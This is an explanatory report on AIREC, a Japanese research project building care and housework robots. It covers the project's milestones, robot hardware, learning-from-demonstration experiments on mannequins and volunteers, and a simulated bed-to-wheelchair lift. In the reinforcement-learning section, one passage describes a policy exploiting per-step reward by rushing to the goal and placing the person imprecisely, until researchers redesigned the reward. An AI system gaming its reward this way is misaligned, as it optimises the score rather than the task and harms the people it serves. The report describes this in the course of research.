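# AIREC, Shigeki Sugano's Moonshot Goal 3 project to build a robot for care and housework

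## The project, its targets and its robots

AIREC (AI-driven Robot for Embrace and Care) is a Japanese research project, and also the name of its robots. The project aims to build a single general-purpose robot that can do housework and can touch, support and lift people who need care. Shigeki Sugano, a professor of mechanical engineering at Waseda University in Tokyo, led it from December 2020 to November 2025. Tetsuya Ogata, who ran much of its AI research, now leads a successor project under the same name. AIREC is part of the Moonshot programme, in which the Japanese government sets research goals for 2050 and funds work towards them for up to ten years. It falls under Goal 3, which is to develop AI robots that learn and act by themselves alongside people. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) funds and manages Goal 3, and each project has one researcher, the project manager,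 who is responsible for designing and running it.

The case for the spending is demographic. Government estimates put the number of people aged 65 or older at about 36.24 million in September 2026, a record 29.6% of the population, according to Xinhua's *Proportion of people aged 65 or older in Japan hits record high* (2026). That share is projected to reach 34.8% by 2040. Meanwhile, the care workforce shrank by about 29,000 in 2023, to 2.126 million, and grew by only 487 people in 2024, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026). Some estimates put the shortage at about 590,000 workers by fiscal 2040. Japanese care workers each lift patients about 40 times a day on average, according to the same article, which helps explain why the project's plans repeatedly mention lifting.

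### One soft machine instead of many

A shortage of care workers doesn't by itself justify building a humanoid, because nursing homes could buy more hoists instead. Sugano's reasons for wanting one versatile machine long predate Moonshot.

As a graduate student at Waseda, Sugano joined Ichiro Kato's team on WABOT-2, a robot that played a keyboard instrument in 1984. WENDY followed in 1999, with passive flexibility in every arm joint. JST's *人に寄り添って家事や医療・福祉を支援 スマートロボットでつなぐAIと社会* (2024) describes it as the first robot to crack an egg cleanly. TWENDY-ONE, from 2007, kept the flexible joints and added enough strength to support a human body. Sugano has since kept trying to combine the delicacy needed to handle an egg with the strength needed to support a person in one robot.

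The main argument for a general-purpose robot is that it would limit the number of robots needed. Care work already has many kinds of automated equipment, and one could turn each into a robot, but Sugano told JST that the number of robots would then become enormous. The alternative is one device that takes over the work of many, as a smartphone does. In his slides for the project, *Smart Robot that is Close to One Person for a Lifetime*, Sugano accepts that dedicated machines can do housework but calls this "a different problem setting", because someone has to arrange the surroundings to suit them.

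The case for a general-purpose robot seems stronger in a private home, which has little space and many small jobs, than in a nursing home, which repeats the same lift all day and could keep one good machine for it. Generality also makes the robot harder to engineer. AIREC needs both the strength to lift a person and the delicacy to feed one, plus a way to determine which to use, whereas a dedicated hoist or feeding robot needs only one of the two.

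### The ladder of autonomy and the milestones

Sugano laid out the route to 2050 as five levels, each describing what a single robot should be able to do.

| Level | Target date | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, solo autonomous | Starting point | One specific task per robot |
| 2, routine autonomous | 2025 | Several kinds of housework and medical work, with routine interaction with people |
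| 3, cooperative autonomous | 2030 | Simple housework, nursing care and medical treatment with human contact, semi-autonomously and in cooperation with people; expresses emotions |
| 4, semi-autonomous | 2040 | Many tasks with human contact, including minimally invasive care and treatment, with emotional interaction |
| 5, fully autonomous | After 2050 | Many tasks with human contact and no help, including invasive medical procedures |

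The English descriptions of levels 3 and 4 are hard to tell apart because both contain the word "semi-autonomous". The Japanese version of the slides, 菅野 (Sugano), in *一人に一台一生寄り添うスマートロボット*, distinguishes them more clearly. At level 4 the robot does customer service and housework alone but still needs a person's cooperation for care and treatment, so care is supposed to become autonomous last.

The milestones are separate from the ladder and more concrete. The 2025 milestone on JST's project page, *Smart Robot that is Close to One Person for a Lifetime*, was robots that "closely resemble human bodies such as the circulatory system and muscles". They were to help with laundry, such as folding clothes, with cooking, such as stirring with kitchen tools, and with transfer between wheelchair and bed. They were also to monitor people's health while communicating in a way that gives peace of mind.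 The Japanese version adds help with eating.

The targets for 2030 covered more tasks: serving customers, cooking, wiping surfaces, helping people walk, wiping their buttocks, and some medical work such as nursing and ultrasound diagnosis. JST said the robots would do this work in public facilities, ordinary homes, nursing homes and hospitals.

The two schemes are not quite consistent. The ladder first includes physical contact with people at level 3, in 2030, but the 2025 milestone already included moving someone between a bed and a wheelchair, which involves about as much contact as any care task. The milestone also did not specify the person's weight, a success rate, or whether a mannequin would count. "Assistance" could mean doing the whole transfer or steadying someone who does most of it. Much of the difficulty in judging AIREC's progress comes from this wording.

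### Two ways of being soft

Ordinary robots are hard and heavy because their makers want accuracy and durability. JST's *Body and control system for smart robots* treats that hardness and weight as a basic safety problem for any robot that works around people. The project responded with a body that is strong enough to support a whole person and has "passive flexibility that does not harm humans even if it collides".

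Passive flexibility comes from the material or mechanism, such as a spring in a joint or gel over a metal shell. It needs no sensors or software, and it works in the first milliseconds of a collision, before any controller has reacted. But designers mostly have to set it in advance, so a joint soft enough to handle an egg may sag under the weight of a person's torso.

Impedance control gets a similar effect from software. The robot measures forces or torques in its arm, and the motors respond as though a spring and a damper connected the hand to its intended position. In its simplest form the commanded force is

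F = K(x_d − x) + D(v_d − v)

where x_d and v_d are the intended position and velocity, x and v are the actual ones, K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and D is the strength of the damper. (Many versions add a term for apparent mass. In a rotating joint, angles and torques replace positions and forces.)

This example uses illustrative numbers, not AIREC's settings. Suppose the robot misjudges where a patient's shoulder is, and its hand comes to rest against the shoulder 5 cm short of its target. Nothing is moving, so the damper exerts no force. With a stiffness K of 400 newtons per metre, the hand pushes with 400 × 0.05 = 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a 2 kg bag. A stiff arm with K = 20,000 would push with 1,000 newtons, or as hard as its motors allowed if that was less.

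The same spring is a problem when the arm has to carry something. If the arm takes 150 newtons of the patient's weight, it sinks by 150 ÷ 400 = 0.375 m before the spring force balances the load. The robot therefore has to stiffen the arm or add an upward force in advance, and both require a decent estimate of the load. Impedance control can make a heavy arm yield, but it cannot make the first instant of a fast collision gentle, because the arm still has its physical mass. It also depends on sensors, motors and software all working. For these reasons, the project team wanted softness in the body as well.

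### Dry-AIREC

Most of the care experiments use Dry-AIREC, a two-armed humanoid with electric motors that Tokyo Robotics built from its existing Torobo robot. "Dry" means conventional hardware, without circulating fluids. The robot has 35 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, according to *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026). It rolls on a base that can travel in any direction, according to 凤凰网, so it does not have to balance on legs while holding someone.

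Each arm has seven joints, each with a torque sensor, and the head carries a pair of colour cameras, according to *Scalable predictive processing framework for multitask caregiving robots* (2025). The waist bends so the robot can reach down to a bed or to someone's feet. Experimenters can switch between position, force and impedance control. The impedance mode simulates a mass, damper and spring, all adjustable, and in *Close-Fitting Dressing Assistance Based on State Estimation of Feet and Garments* (2025) it was used to soften joints that might touch a person. Rubber on the fingertips and palms improves the grip, according to *Dual-arm Motion Generation for Repositioning Care based on Deep Predictive Learning* (2024), and JST describes a skin-like gel on the robot's surface. The arm follows when a person holds and pushes it.

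Dry-AIREC has some passive softness at the surface, but its compliance under load comes largely from control. Its limited strength is a greater constraint. Miller and colleagues, who used it to move a light mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair in a 2026 experiment, put its maximum payload at about 35 kg, a limit set by the torque its joints can produce. That is too little to carry most adults, but it may be enough to turn someone in bed or raise their upper body, since the mattress supports much of the weight.

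Seven of these robots, from three successive versions, were running by the end of Sugano's project, according to the final report, *一人に一台一生寄り添うスマートロボット* (菅野, Sugano). Some worked in rooms at Waseda that imitate a home, a hospital and a café. Others went to partners, including a research institute with a mock convenience store.

### AIREC-Basic

Hitachi developed AIREC-Basic, a simplified two-armed robot on a mobile base, for everyday household tasks and for research on transferring skills between different kinds of robot. Several have been running since fiscal 2024. Much of the engineering went into teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely to record training examples. The stereo camera on the robot's head turns with the operator's face. The system can also adjust the balance between transmitting position and joint torque during a task, because folding a shirt and pulling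 wet laundry out of a drum need different mixtures of the two. AIREC-Basic is relevant to the project's housework goal but provides little evidence about lifting people.

### The dry-wet robot

The muscles and circulatory system mentioned in the 2025 milestone refer to the third body. Sugano's idea was to keep the metal skeleton of an ordinary machine and model the rest on animals. Fluid would drive the joints, and soft filling would close the gaps between parts. Oil, coolant, lubricant and material to repair damage would circulate through the body. No complete robot of this kind exists, but Sugano's final report gives bench results for several of its parts.

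The hydraulic upper body progressed furthest. Its second rotary version runs the oil through channels inside the actuators and the structure, with swivel joints where the parts turn. This removed the external hoses that had worked loose and leaked. It lifted 30 kg with two arms. In theory the design can lift 80 kg or more, and Sugano planned further work to reach that. The difference matters for care because 80 kg is enough to lift many adults, while 30 kg is slightly less than Dry-AIREC can already carry. A matching hydraulic hand crushed empty cans, and its latest version can be attached to the upper body. The team also built a two-axis arm that uses a fluid whose properties change in a magnetic field. The arm can switch almost instantly between exerting high force and yielding to a push.

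The project worked on two forms of self-repair. One is a soft polymer, meant for skin, that rejoins after it tears. The other imitates blood clotting. The team made hydrogel capsules about 80 micrometres across to act as artificial platelets, and worked out how to form channels about 200 micrometres wide inside a gel to carry them. A finger-shaped model with two degrees of freedom showed how these pieces might be combined, but it is still some way from a robot that can heal a cut while it works.

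For the skin, the researchers built a stretchable touch sensor that contains liquid. Tubes link several sensors in a chain so that the liquid can circulate among them. The team tested the sensor on an existing robot hand.

Sugano reports that the team established the separate technologies but did not get as far as combining them all. This is a large omission because the design's whole appeal lies in combining strong arms, a soft skin and a repair system, which each solve a different problem. Nobody yet knows whether one body can hold all of them without leaking or becoming too heavy to be safe. The project's experience of touching people therefore comes from Dry-AIREC, which uses electric motors and impedance control.

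### A new competition and a new project manager

The project had grown to 15 principal investigators by its end. JST's 2025 project sheet, *Smart Robot that is Close to One Person for a Lifetime*, lists eleven institutions: Waseda, Meijo, Kobe, Tokyo, Tokyo Denki and Tokyo Women's Medical universities; the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology; the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology; the National Center of Neurology and Psychiatry; the University of Edinburgh; and Hitachi. They divided the work into the robot's body, its intelligence, its uses in welfare and medicine, and the social and ethical issues of deploying it.

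On 28 November 2025 the government's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI) decided to continue Goal 3 but change its targets, mainly because of foreign competition. In its decision, which programme director Yasuo Kuniyoshi quotes in 國吉 (2026), *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」*, the council noted that developers in the United States and China were connecting generative AI to humanoid robots and testing them in factories and warehouses. It called for a focus on general-purpose autonomous humanoids, on the grounds that people have designed the world's tools and rooms for human bodies.

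The 2050 targets stayed the same, but the 2030 targets changed considerably, as a side-by-side list in CSTI's draft evaluation, *ムーンショット型研究開発制度５年目評価について* (2025), shows. An earlier target was a robot that at least 90% of people would feel comfortable acting alongside, under set rules. The new one is a prototype humanoid that can complete a series of tasks in a particular workplace, with human support, while adapting to changes, and that private investors would be willing to back. The council also wanted a new generation of researchers in charge and a renewal plan that considered reopening the competition for projects.

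JST did reopen it, and in May 2026 chose 14 project managers from 53 applications (JST, 2026). Ogata's application was one of 3 selected from 11 in the largest category, integrated research, for which Kuniyoshi gives a budget of 3 billion yen per project in direct costs over five years. Ogata's earlier work centred on deep predictive learning, which trains a network on demonstrations to predict a robot's next sensations and movements. The new plan combines this with a more powerful humanoid body. The published summary does not mention circulating fluids or self-repair.

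Ogata's milestone for 2030 is for the robot to change a diaper. This is probably a better target than the old list of cooking, customer service and ultrasound, though it may look like a retreat. The robot has to turn the person, clean them and change what they are wearing, in the right order and against bare skin. Kuniyoshi describes it as a representative task that contains all the basic movements of care, and says nursing staff badly want help with it. The milestone still gives no success rate and does not specify who will be in the bed.

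## Laboratory experiments with movements learned from demonstration

The project mainly uses deep predictive learning, which Ogata's group has been developing since 2014, to teach Dry-AIREC care movements. The method has produced high success rates from very few demonstrations, but the hardest care task completed with it, raising someone from lying to sitting, was performed on an 8 kg mannequin.

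### How the robot learns from a demonstration

Suzuki, Ito and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Predictive Learning*, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. An operator teleoperates the robot through the task. The robot records its camera images and joint readings at a fixed rate, for example 20 times a second.
2. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory of earlier steps forward, trains on the recordings. At each step it takes the current readings and predicts the next ones. Training reduces the gap between the prediction and what the robot recorded.
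3. At run time the robot feeds live readings into the network and uses the predicted joint angles as its next command. It moves, reads its sensors and repeats the cycle.

Researchers don't have to label the data, because the next moment in each recording serves as the correct answer. They also don't have to write a physical model of the patient or the bed.

Miyake, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Predictive Learning with Proprioceptive and Visual Attention*, used the method to raise a mannequin from lying to sitting. Training minimised the error

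E = Σ [(Î − I)² + (Ĵ − J)²] + E_a

where I is the next camera image, J is the next set of joint angles and torques, the hats mark the network's predictions, and E_a is a term for visual attention. The sum runs over the time steps. Only the angles drive the robot, but predicting the other readings stops the network from relying too much on the joints alone. A network that predicted only angles could score well by continuing whatever the arm was already doing, whether or not the hand had hit something.

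*Realtime Motion Generation with Active Perception Using Attention Mechanism for Cooking Robot* (Saito, Hiramoto and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the constant correction from live readings matters. When Dry-AIREC made scrambled eggs by replaying an operator's recorded movements exactly, it left some egg raw and burned other parts. The researchers then trained a network on 32 demonstrations with four egg mixtures and two temperatures. Using the network, the robot succeeded in 36 of 40 trials with those mixtures and in 47 of 60 with six unfamiliar ingredients. Success meant no raw egg, no burning and no lump larger than 15 cm.

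The network received no information about the heat setting, according to the final report by 菅野 (Sugano), so it had to adjust based on what the robot saw and felt. The robot stirred widely while the egg was liquid, then flipped and split it as it set. Cheese, which is sticky and stretchy, was the hardest addition, and the robot succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with it.

Feedback also helps explain why a few demonstrations can be enough. Suzuki and colleagues assume that the network's predictions will be imperfect and use new readings to compensate for differences between training and reality. Each recording also supplies many training steps. Miyake's nine demonstrations had 260 steps each, or 2,340 in total. But those steps overlap heavily, so the network learned from only nine versions of one movement, with the same mannequin and bed. I think the narrowness of the task matters at least as much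 as the cleverness of the learning method.

The network outputs the movement that usually came next in the demonstrations. It has no goal and no measure of the patient's comfort. If a person slides sideways or grabs the bed rail, and no demonstration contained anything similar, the network's next command may be useless or harmful. The method also needs an operator who can perform the task through the robot, and the project's attempt to teleoperate a full lift failed.

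### What attention adds

A robot's camera is little help when its own arm blocks the view, and its torque readings carry little information before its hand touches anything. Attention is a learned weighting that lets the network rely more on some inputs than others. When Saito and colleagues removed it from the egg-cooking network, all five trials failed under conditions where the full network had always succeeded. In four, the robot pushed the pot wall so hard that it exceeded its torque limit and stopped. In the fifth, it stirred only the part of the pot that its arm left visible.

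Visual attention reduces an image to a few points. The network computes a map f of how strongly some learned feature appears at each position (i, j), and turns the map into weights:

a(i, j) = exp(f(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(f(i′, j′)/τ)

The weights add up to 1, and a smaller τ concentrates them on the strongest positions. Averaging the image coordinates with these weights gives one point. Miyake's network tracked five such points in a 64 × 64 colour image, and the term E_a penalised points that jumped between steps. Nobody chose what the points should follow, and they settled around the mannequin's neck, the robot's hand and the bed's left handrail. These positions indicate where the body is and how high the bed is.

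Proprioceptive attention does a similar job for the robot's sense of its own body, meaning its joint angles and torques. The network passes readings from the 14 arm joints through two filters, one covering three neighbouring joints and one covering five, and learns how to mix the results in proportions that can change during the movement. In Miyake's experiment, the network mostly used the wider filter for angles and the narrower one for torques, and the balance fluctuated when lifting began. The researchers infer that these fluctuations helped the network recognise the change from reaching to lifting. Their interpretation is plausible, but the comparison with a network that lacked the mechanism is stronger evidence.

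### Raising a mannequin

In the lying-to-sitting experiment, Miyake and colleagues wanted Dry-AIREC to determine the position, direction and speed of its movements itself. Caregivers had to set these by hand on earlier nursing robots such as RoNA, which could already lift patients weighing up to 227 kg.

The 180 cm mannequin lay on its back with its legs bent. Dry-AIREC started with both arms above it. The robot's right hand moved to steady the legs while its left hand slid between the neck and the bed. The left hand then raised the upper body. Reaching and lifting need opposite responses to contact, because a force of about 1 newton could shift the mannequin by accident, while raising it took about 30 newtons.

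The operator wore a motion-capture suit and used soft impedance settings for reaching and hard ones for lifting. In soft mode a force of 3 newtons moved the hand 1 cm, and in hard mode it took 8 newtons. At 30 newtons, the hand would sag about 10 cm below its target in soft mode and about 4 cm in hard mode. This kind of displacement also distorted the recorded joint angles, so the researchers used the torque readings to correct the angles before training. They kept the arms in hard mode throughout the tests, so reaching gently depended on the path the network generated.

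The nine demonstrations included three at each bed height of 59, 65 and 71 cm. The tests added heights of 56, 62 and 68 cm. Reaching counted as successful if the hands made contact in the right places and torque at the left wrist stayed below 1 newton-metre. Lifting counted as successful if that torque exceeded 1 newton-metre and the mannequin's posture changed.

With proprioceptive attention, the robot completed all 30 trials at the familiar heights and 27 of 30 at the new ones. The comparison network, which had only visual attention, failed all 60 trials during reaching, usually by hitting the mannequin's head. When trained on a single bed height, it could reach past the head at that height but failed at others. Proprioceptive attention therefore helped the network handle variation in bed height. However, two of the three new heights lay between demonstrated heights, and the third was only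 3 cm below the lowest, so the test went only slightly beyond the training data.

The torque limit is a weak measure of safety. At a contact point 10 cm from the wrist joint's axis, a torque of 1 newton-metre would correspond to a force of 10 newtons, but a force directed through the axis would produce no torque. The researchers did not measure pressure on the mannequin's surface, which would matter more for skin.

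The mannequin's weight is a larger problem. A 60 kg person weighs 7.5 times as much. If the required force grew in proportion, it would reach about 225 newtons, and an arm in the same hard mode would sag by about 28 cm. By this crude estimate, the settings would probably have to change considerably for a real adult. A stiffer arm would also yield less in a collision.

#### One network for two tasks

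A general-purpose robot also needs to learn more than one task without losing the first. Hayato Idei and colleagues tested this in *Scalable predictive processing framework for multitask caregiving robots*, training one network both to raise a mannequin and to wipe its body with a towel. They left out attention modules and fed in the raw images and joint readings, more than 32,000 numbers at each step. At each step the network minimised

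F = ½(x − x̂)² + W Σ D_KL[q(z) ‖ p(z)]

The first term is the prediction error, the gap between the actual readings x and the predicted readings x̂. In the second term, z stands for the network's hidden states, which represent its estimate of what is happening. The prior p(z) is the estimate based on earlier steps, and the posterior q(z) is the estimate after the network updates it using the prediction errors. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, and the sum covers the network's three levels. The researchers set the weight W to 0.005, which allowed the posterior to move fairly freely away from the prior.

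Miyake's network took in new readings at each step. Idei's also went back over the previous 30 steps and adjusted its hidden states 50 times before moving on.

The researchers trained the network on 18 recorded sequences, nine of repositioning and nine of wiping, and tested it on six others recorded at the same three bed heights. The network's highest level changed most at transitions between stages, such as the start of lifting, although nobody had marked those transitions. The network could predict the outline of the mannequin's body behind the robot's arms. When the researchers gave it only coarse images, joint readings made up for part of the lost detail. Adding wiping data did not significantly affect its predictions for repositioning, but adding repositioning data made its predictions for wiping slightly worse.

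The recordings came from teleoperating Dry-AIREC, and the researchers tested how well the network predicted sequences it had not trained on. The network never controlled the robot. Sugano's final report describes the model as applied to the real robot, but the paper explicitly states that no real-time control experiments were done.

This difference matters because a recorded arm goes to the right place however bad the network's predictions are. When a network controls the arm, a small mistake changes what the robot senses next and can lead to a bigger one. Speed was another obstacle, since the network ran at about 3 steps a second even with the coarsest images, compared with 20 for Miyake's. The researchers ran many repeat tests, but all of them were based on the same six recordings. The study is decent evidence that two care tasks can share a network, but it doesn't show whether that network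 could perform either of them.

### From mannequins to people

Dry-AIREC also learned to put a sock on a person's foot, which takes less force than raising a body. The robot has to stretch the sock, pull it in the right direction and get it past the heel, where it tends to catch. In *Close-Fitting Dressing Assistance Based on State Estimation of Feet and Garments*, Takuma Tsukakoshi, Tamon Miyake and colleagues trained the robot on 12 demonstrations with a mannequin's foot, then tested it on ten participants.

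A human foot differs from a mannequin's in colour as well as shape, so the researchers did not want the network to depend on raw images. They used two existing vision models, SAM2 to extract silhouettes of the foot and sock, and Depth Anything to estimate the relative distance of each part. The network combined these with joint angles, torques and readings from touch sensors on the robot's thumbs. In tests on the mannequin that began with the toes already in the sock, the robot finished putting the sock on in all 20 trials with the vision models and in none without them.

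With the ten participants, the robot succeeded in 42 of 50 trials against the background used in training and 37 of 50 against a new one. Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), an established method that predicts movements in short blocks, succeeded in 33 trials against the training background and none against the new one. Diffusion Policy, which generates movements by refining random noise, never completed the task. All three learned from only 12 demonstrations, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they would rank with several hundred.

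Results depended heavily on foot size:

| Foot size | Successes with the new network | Successes with ACT |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 cm | 26 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| 24–25 cm | 28 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| 25–26 cm | 21 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| 26–27 cm | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The mannequin's foot was only 19 cm long, so the network worked despite a real change in size. On larger feet, though, the arms rose too early and the sock caught on the heel. Each participant had ten trials with each method, so the bottom row represents one person.

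With people, unlike with the mannequin, toenails also snagged the sock and stiff ankles made it harder to get the toes in. The researchers left a rigorous evaluation of that first step for later work, along with any response to a foot that moves unexpectedly. The thumb sensors recorded steady forces of about 19 to 22 newtons, but the thumbs were gripping the sock, so these readings do not directly show how hard it pressed on the foot. The paper does not give the participants' ages or state of health.

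#### Rolling someone onto their side

The gap between mannequins and people was wider when the robot touched the body directly. Matsumura, Miyake and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repositioning from Supine to Lateral with a Humanoid Robot Based on Body Modeling*, used an explicit model of the body to automate the roll from back to side, instead of a movement learned from demonstrations. A wide-angle camera and a depth camera on the robot's head locate the person's joints. The software then models the area where the body meets the bed as a truncated cone, rolls that cone through 90 degrees, and calculates the path each joint should follow. Each person gets an individual path without training data for the movement, but the method depends on the cone describing their body reasonably well.

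The model also determines when each hand should push. The researchers divided the body into upper and lower parts and calculated the turning forces on each. By this calculation, the shoulder should need less force if the knee turns first, presumably because the twisting hips already pull the trunk round. The researchers did not measure this reduction on people.

In the 2025 experiment, the robot lifted one side of every mannequin by more than 48 degrees. According to 菅野 (Sugano), the team also compared the model's paths with the movements of elderly people being repositioned in a care facility. This comparison tests whether the paths are realistic, but he gives no figures for how closely they matched. It was separate from the trials in which the robot moved anyone.

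In a follow-up study, *It Worked on a Mannequin, But Not on a Human*, Matsumura, Miyake and colleagues first had the robot turn six mannequins of different sizes fully onto their sides, moving the left knee 30 degrees before lifting the shoulder. All six attempts succeeded. They then tried the procedure on seven healthy volunteers, aged from their 20s to their 60s, with the knee leading by 0, 15 or 30 degrees.

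The researchers abandoned the 0-degree version, which pushed the knee and shoulder together, after some volunteers reported pain. Problems remained when the robot turned the knee first. Its fingers caught painfully on a shoulder as the hand went in, and its arm pressed down on the shoulder while turning it. One suggestion was to push the knees further inward. These problems had not prevented the robot from turning a mannequin. The team now proposes a lower-friction hand that enters from the side, though this may involve a trade-off with grip, which the rubber on Dry-AIREC's hands is there to improve.

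### What these results imply for frail patients

Health professionals who took part in the rolling experiment pointed out that people who need frequent turning often have fragile skin or contractures, which are stiffened joints that no longer move through their normal range. A contracture might make the knee-first turn painful or impossible, and a hand that would only rub a healthy shoulder could tear fragile skin. Unlike the volunteers, some patients with dementia or after a stroke also cannot tell the researchers to stop.

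The samples are too small to reveal uncommon problems. If a movement hurt one person in 20, there would be about a 70% chance that nobody in a group of seven was affected. Miyake's 30 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level. At 40 lifts a day, that would mean up to four failures daily. This calculation applies only to repeated trials with the same light mannequin, not to patients who are heavier, stiffer or frightened.

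Mannequins are still suitable for testing whether a hand can reach the back without striking the head, and healthy volunteers are well suited to finding painful movements early. Neither can establish a safe limit for frail skin and joints. The project has begun collecting more relevant data. Its 2024 progress report, by 菅野 (Sugano), describes measuring contact forces during back-to-side repositioning in a care facility. Comparing those forces with the robot's own would be more informative than more successful mannequin trials.

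## Lifting a person, learned in simulation

The attempt to teleoperate a full lift failed because the mannequin kept slipping faster than an expert operator, working through a robotic puppet, could react. Miller and colleagues, from Edinburgh, Waseda and three other institutions, instead used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In their November 2026 paper, funded by Ogata's successor project, Dry-AIREC carries a mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without anyone intervening during the lift.

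This is the project's most impressive result on lifting, but the network adapted to different bodies and sudden pushes only in simulation. The real robot replayed recorded movements with a 15 kg mannequin.

### Why the lift is hard to learn

At each step, a network called the policy receives the state of the robot and of the person it is lifting, and outputs a small change for every joint. Dry-AIREC has 35 degrees of freedom: 14 in the arms, 12 in the hands, and 3 each in the head, torso and base. The simulated person adds 15 more, including the neck, elbows, hips and knees. At 30 steps a second, a 10-second transfer has 300 steps with 50 positions each, for a total of 15,000 numbers to get right.

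Contact makes it harder to learn a movement by trial and error. During training, the policy adds random noise to its movements and keeps the changes that raise the reward. In open space, a slightly different movement gives a slightly different result, which helps the network learn which changes are better. When an arm is between a person's back and the mattress, an equally small change may make the robot hit the bed or let the person's leg fall.

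The sequence is also long, and its steps don't repeat. A walking robot can apply what it learns in one stride to the next, but a robot transferring a person slides its arms in, lifts, turns, carries and lowers only once each. A poor grip at the start may not cause trouble until the person reaches the wheelchair.

### Guiding the search

Miller and colleagues left the learning algorithm alone, a standard one that limits how much each update can change the policy. They changed what the network observes and what earns a reward. The guidance part of the reward is

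R_guidance = R_SIE + σ R_HOP

where R_SIE rewards getting close to the body, R_HOP rewards moving it along a suggested path, and σ is a gate between 0 and 1 that controls whether the robot gets paid for transport.

**Sparse Interaction Edges (SIE)** are lines between chosen points on the robot and chosen points on the body. The robot has eight such points, on its base, chest, upper arms, forearms and hands. The person has five, at the shoulders, thighs and waist. Earlier methods typically gave the network joint angles but based the reward on distances in the room, so the network had to work out the relation between them. Here it observes the same distances that determine its reward. Each distance d becomes a score through

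D(d, k) = 1 − tanh(d/k)

which is 1 at zero distance and falls towards 0 further away. R_SIE is the average score over the eight robot points, with an offset so that the robot earns the maximum at an object's surface instead of its centre.

The bandwidth k sets how quickly the score falls. Researchers usually tune it by trial and error, but Miller and colleagues calculate it by choosing the score r₀ that the robot should get at a known distance δ:

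k = 2δ / ln((2 − r₀)/r₀)

For the suggested path, δ is 0.25 m and r₀ is 0.05, so k = 0.5 / ln 39, or about 0.14 m. A shoulder 25 cm from its target then scores 0.05, and one at half that distance scores about 0.28, so the score rises noticeably from the start as the shoulder moves closer. With k = 1 m, the shoulder would already score 0.76 at 25 cm, and moving closer would add little. With k = 0.03 m, it would score almost zero at 25 cm, and the network would get no useful signal about which way to move.

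**Interaction Gated Transport (IGT)** stops the robot from earning transport reward for a body that it has thrown. The gate is a sigmoid, a smooth switch:

σ = 1 / (1 + e^((d − d₀)/k))

In this formula, k sets how sharply the gate closes, and d is the longest of the lines from the hands and forearms to the body, so one hand drifting away is enough to close the gate. For the human transfer, the robot earns half the transport reward at d₀ = 0.3 m. With an illustrative k of 0.05 m, it would earn 88% of the reward at 0.2 m and about 2% at 0.5 m. The gate depends only on distance, so a hand hovering beside the body counts the same as one supporting it.

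**The Hinted Object Path (HOP)** is a rough route for the person's body. The researchers used one because a reward based only on distance to the wheelchair would favour a straight line, which may run through an armrest or another obstacle. They drew a curve for each of the five body points, adjusting it by eye in a 3D view of the scene, and divided it into 100 waypoints. The points must reach their waypoints in order, to within 25 cm. R_HOP depends partly on how close the points are to their next waypoints and partly on how many are within 25 cm of them.

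The policy can succeed without following the suggested path. In training for the nearer wheelchair, the simulated body completed the whole path after about 5 million steps, then gradually departed from it while the transfers still succeeded. The guidance terms contributed only about 5–10% of the total reward. The rest came from placing the body accurately, returning the robot to its resting posture and staying upright.

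Miller and colleagues also had to correct the placement reward. At first, the robot received reward at every step for being near the goal, so it rushed there to accumulate more and placed the body less precisely. They switched to rewarding the change in the score u from one step to the next. Over an attempt, these changes add up to u_T − u_0, the final score minus the initial one, so arriving early no longer increased the total reward.

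All this reduces what the robot has to discover by trial and error. The researchers assigned its hands to the person's left shoulder and thigh, and its arms to the right shoulder and thigh, partly for comfort, which more or less describes a cradle carry before training begins. Specifying this much is still much less work than demonstrating the lift, which their operator could not do reliably.

### Results in simulation

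The baseline used the same algorithm without the three devices. It observed joint angles and hand positions, and received reward for reaching the body and moving it towards the goal. The researchers trained both versions five times on each task, with a different random seed each time.

With the wheelchair nearby, the robot trained with the baseline method typically threw the person, dropped them into its other hand, or lifted them by one thigh or the head. With the wheelchair further away and an obstacle in between, it carried the person upside down by the ankles in one seed, launched them overhead and behind itself in two, flipped them through a full circle in another, and succeeded in the fifth. With the new method, the robot carried the person in much the same way in every seed of both tasks. This is a large improvement, but Miller and colleagues don't give the percentage of attempts that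 succeeded.

The researchers added the devices one at a time in a simpler task, where the robot had to move a 50 cm wide ball from a table into a raised box more than 2.5 m away. With the baseline method, the robot pushed the ball with one hand. Once the interaction edges were added, it wrapped both arms around the ball and lifted it, but then threw it. With the gate, it held on but still ran into the side of the box. Adding the hinted path got the ball over the edge. The researchers didn't test the devices this way in the human tasks, so how much each contributes to lifting a person is less clear.

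Training reached good performance on the human transfer within about an hour on one consumer graphics card, which ran 2,048 copies of the scene at once.

#### Different bodies and sudden pushes

Miller and colleagues varied the simulated person's mass from 11 to 33 kg. Across 1,000 attempts, the policy moved the body along roughly the same path regardless of mass, though lighter bodies travelled slightly higher. The researchers also varied height from 115 to 180 cm, and the robot completed the transfer "in most cases". The shortest person's feet started on the robot's hand, and the tallest person barely fitted in the compact Japanese wheelchair.

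The researchers trained separate policies for variation in mass and variation in size, although the paper's abstract describes a single policy that adapts to both. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one network can handle a person who is both unusually tall and unusually heavy. The simulated bodies were also very light. Even the heaviest weighed much less than a healthy adult 155 cm tall, who would weigh at least about 44 kg.

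To imitate spasms and tremors, the researchers pushed the simulated person's chest with a random force of 300 to 500 newtons. Each time step, a thirtieth of a second, had a 10% chance of a push, or about three pushes a second. If each push lasted one step, a force of 400 newtons would change the speed of a free 22 kg body by about 0.6 m/s. That is a serious jolt, but a real spasm can last much longer and also bend the body.

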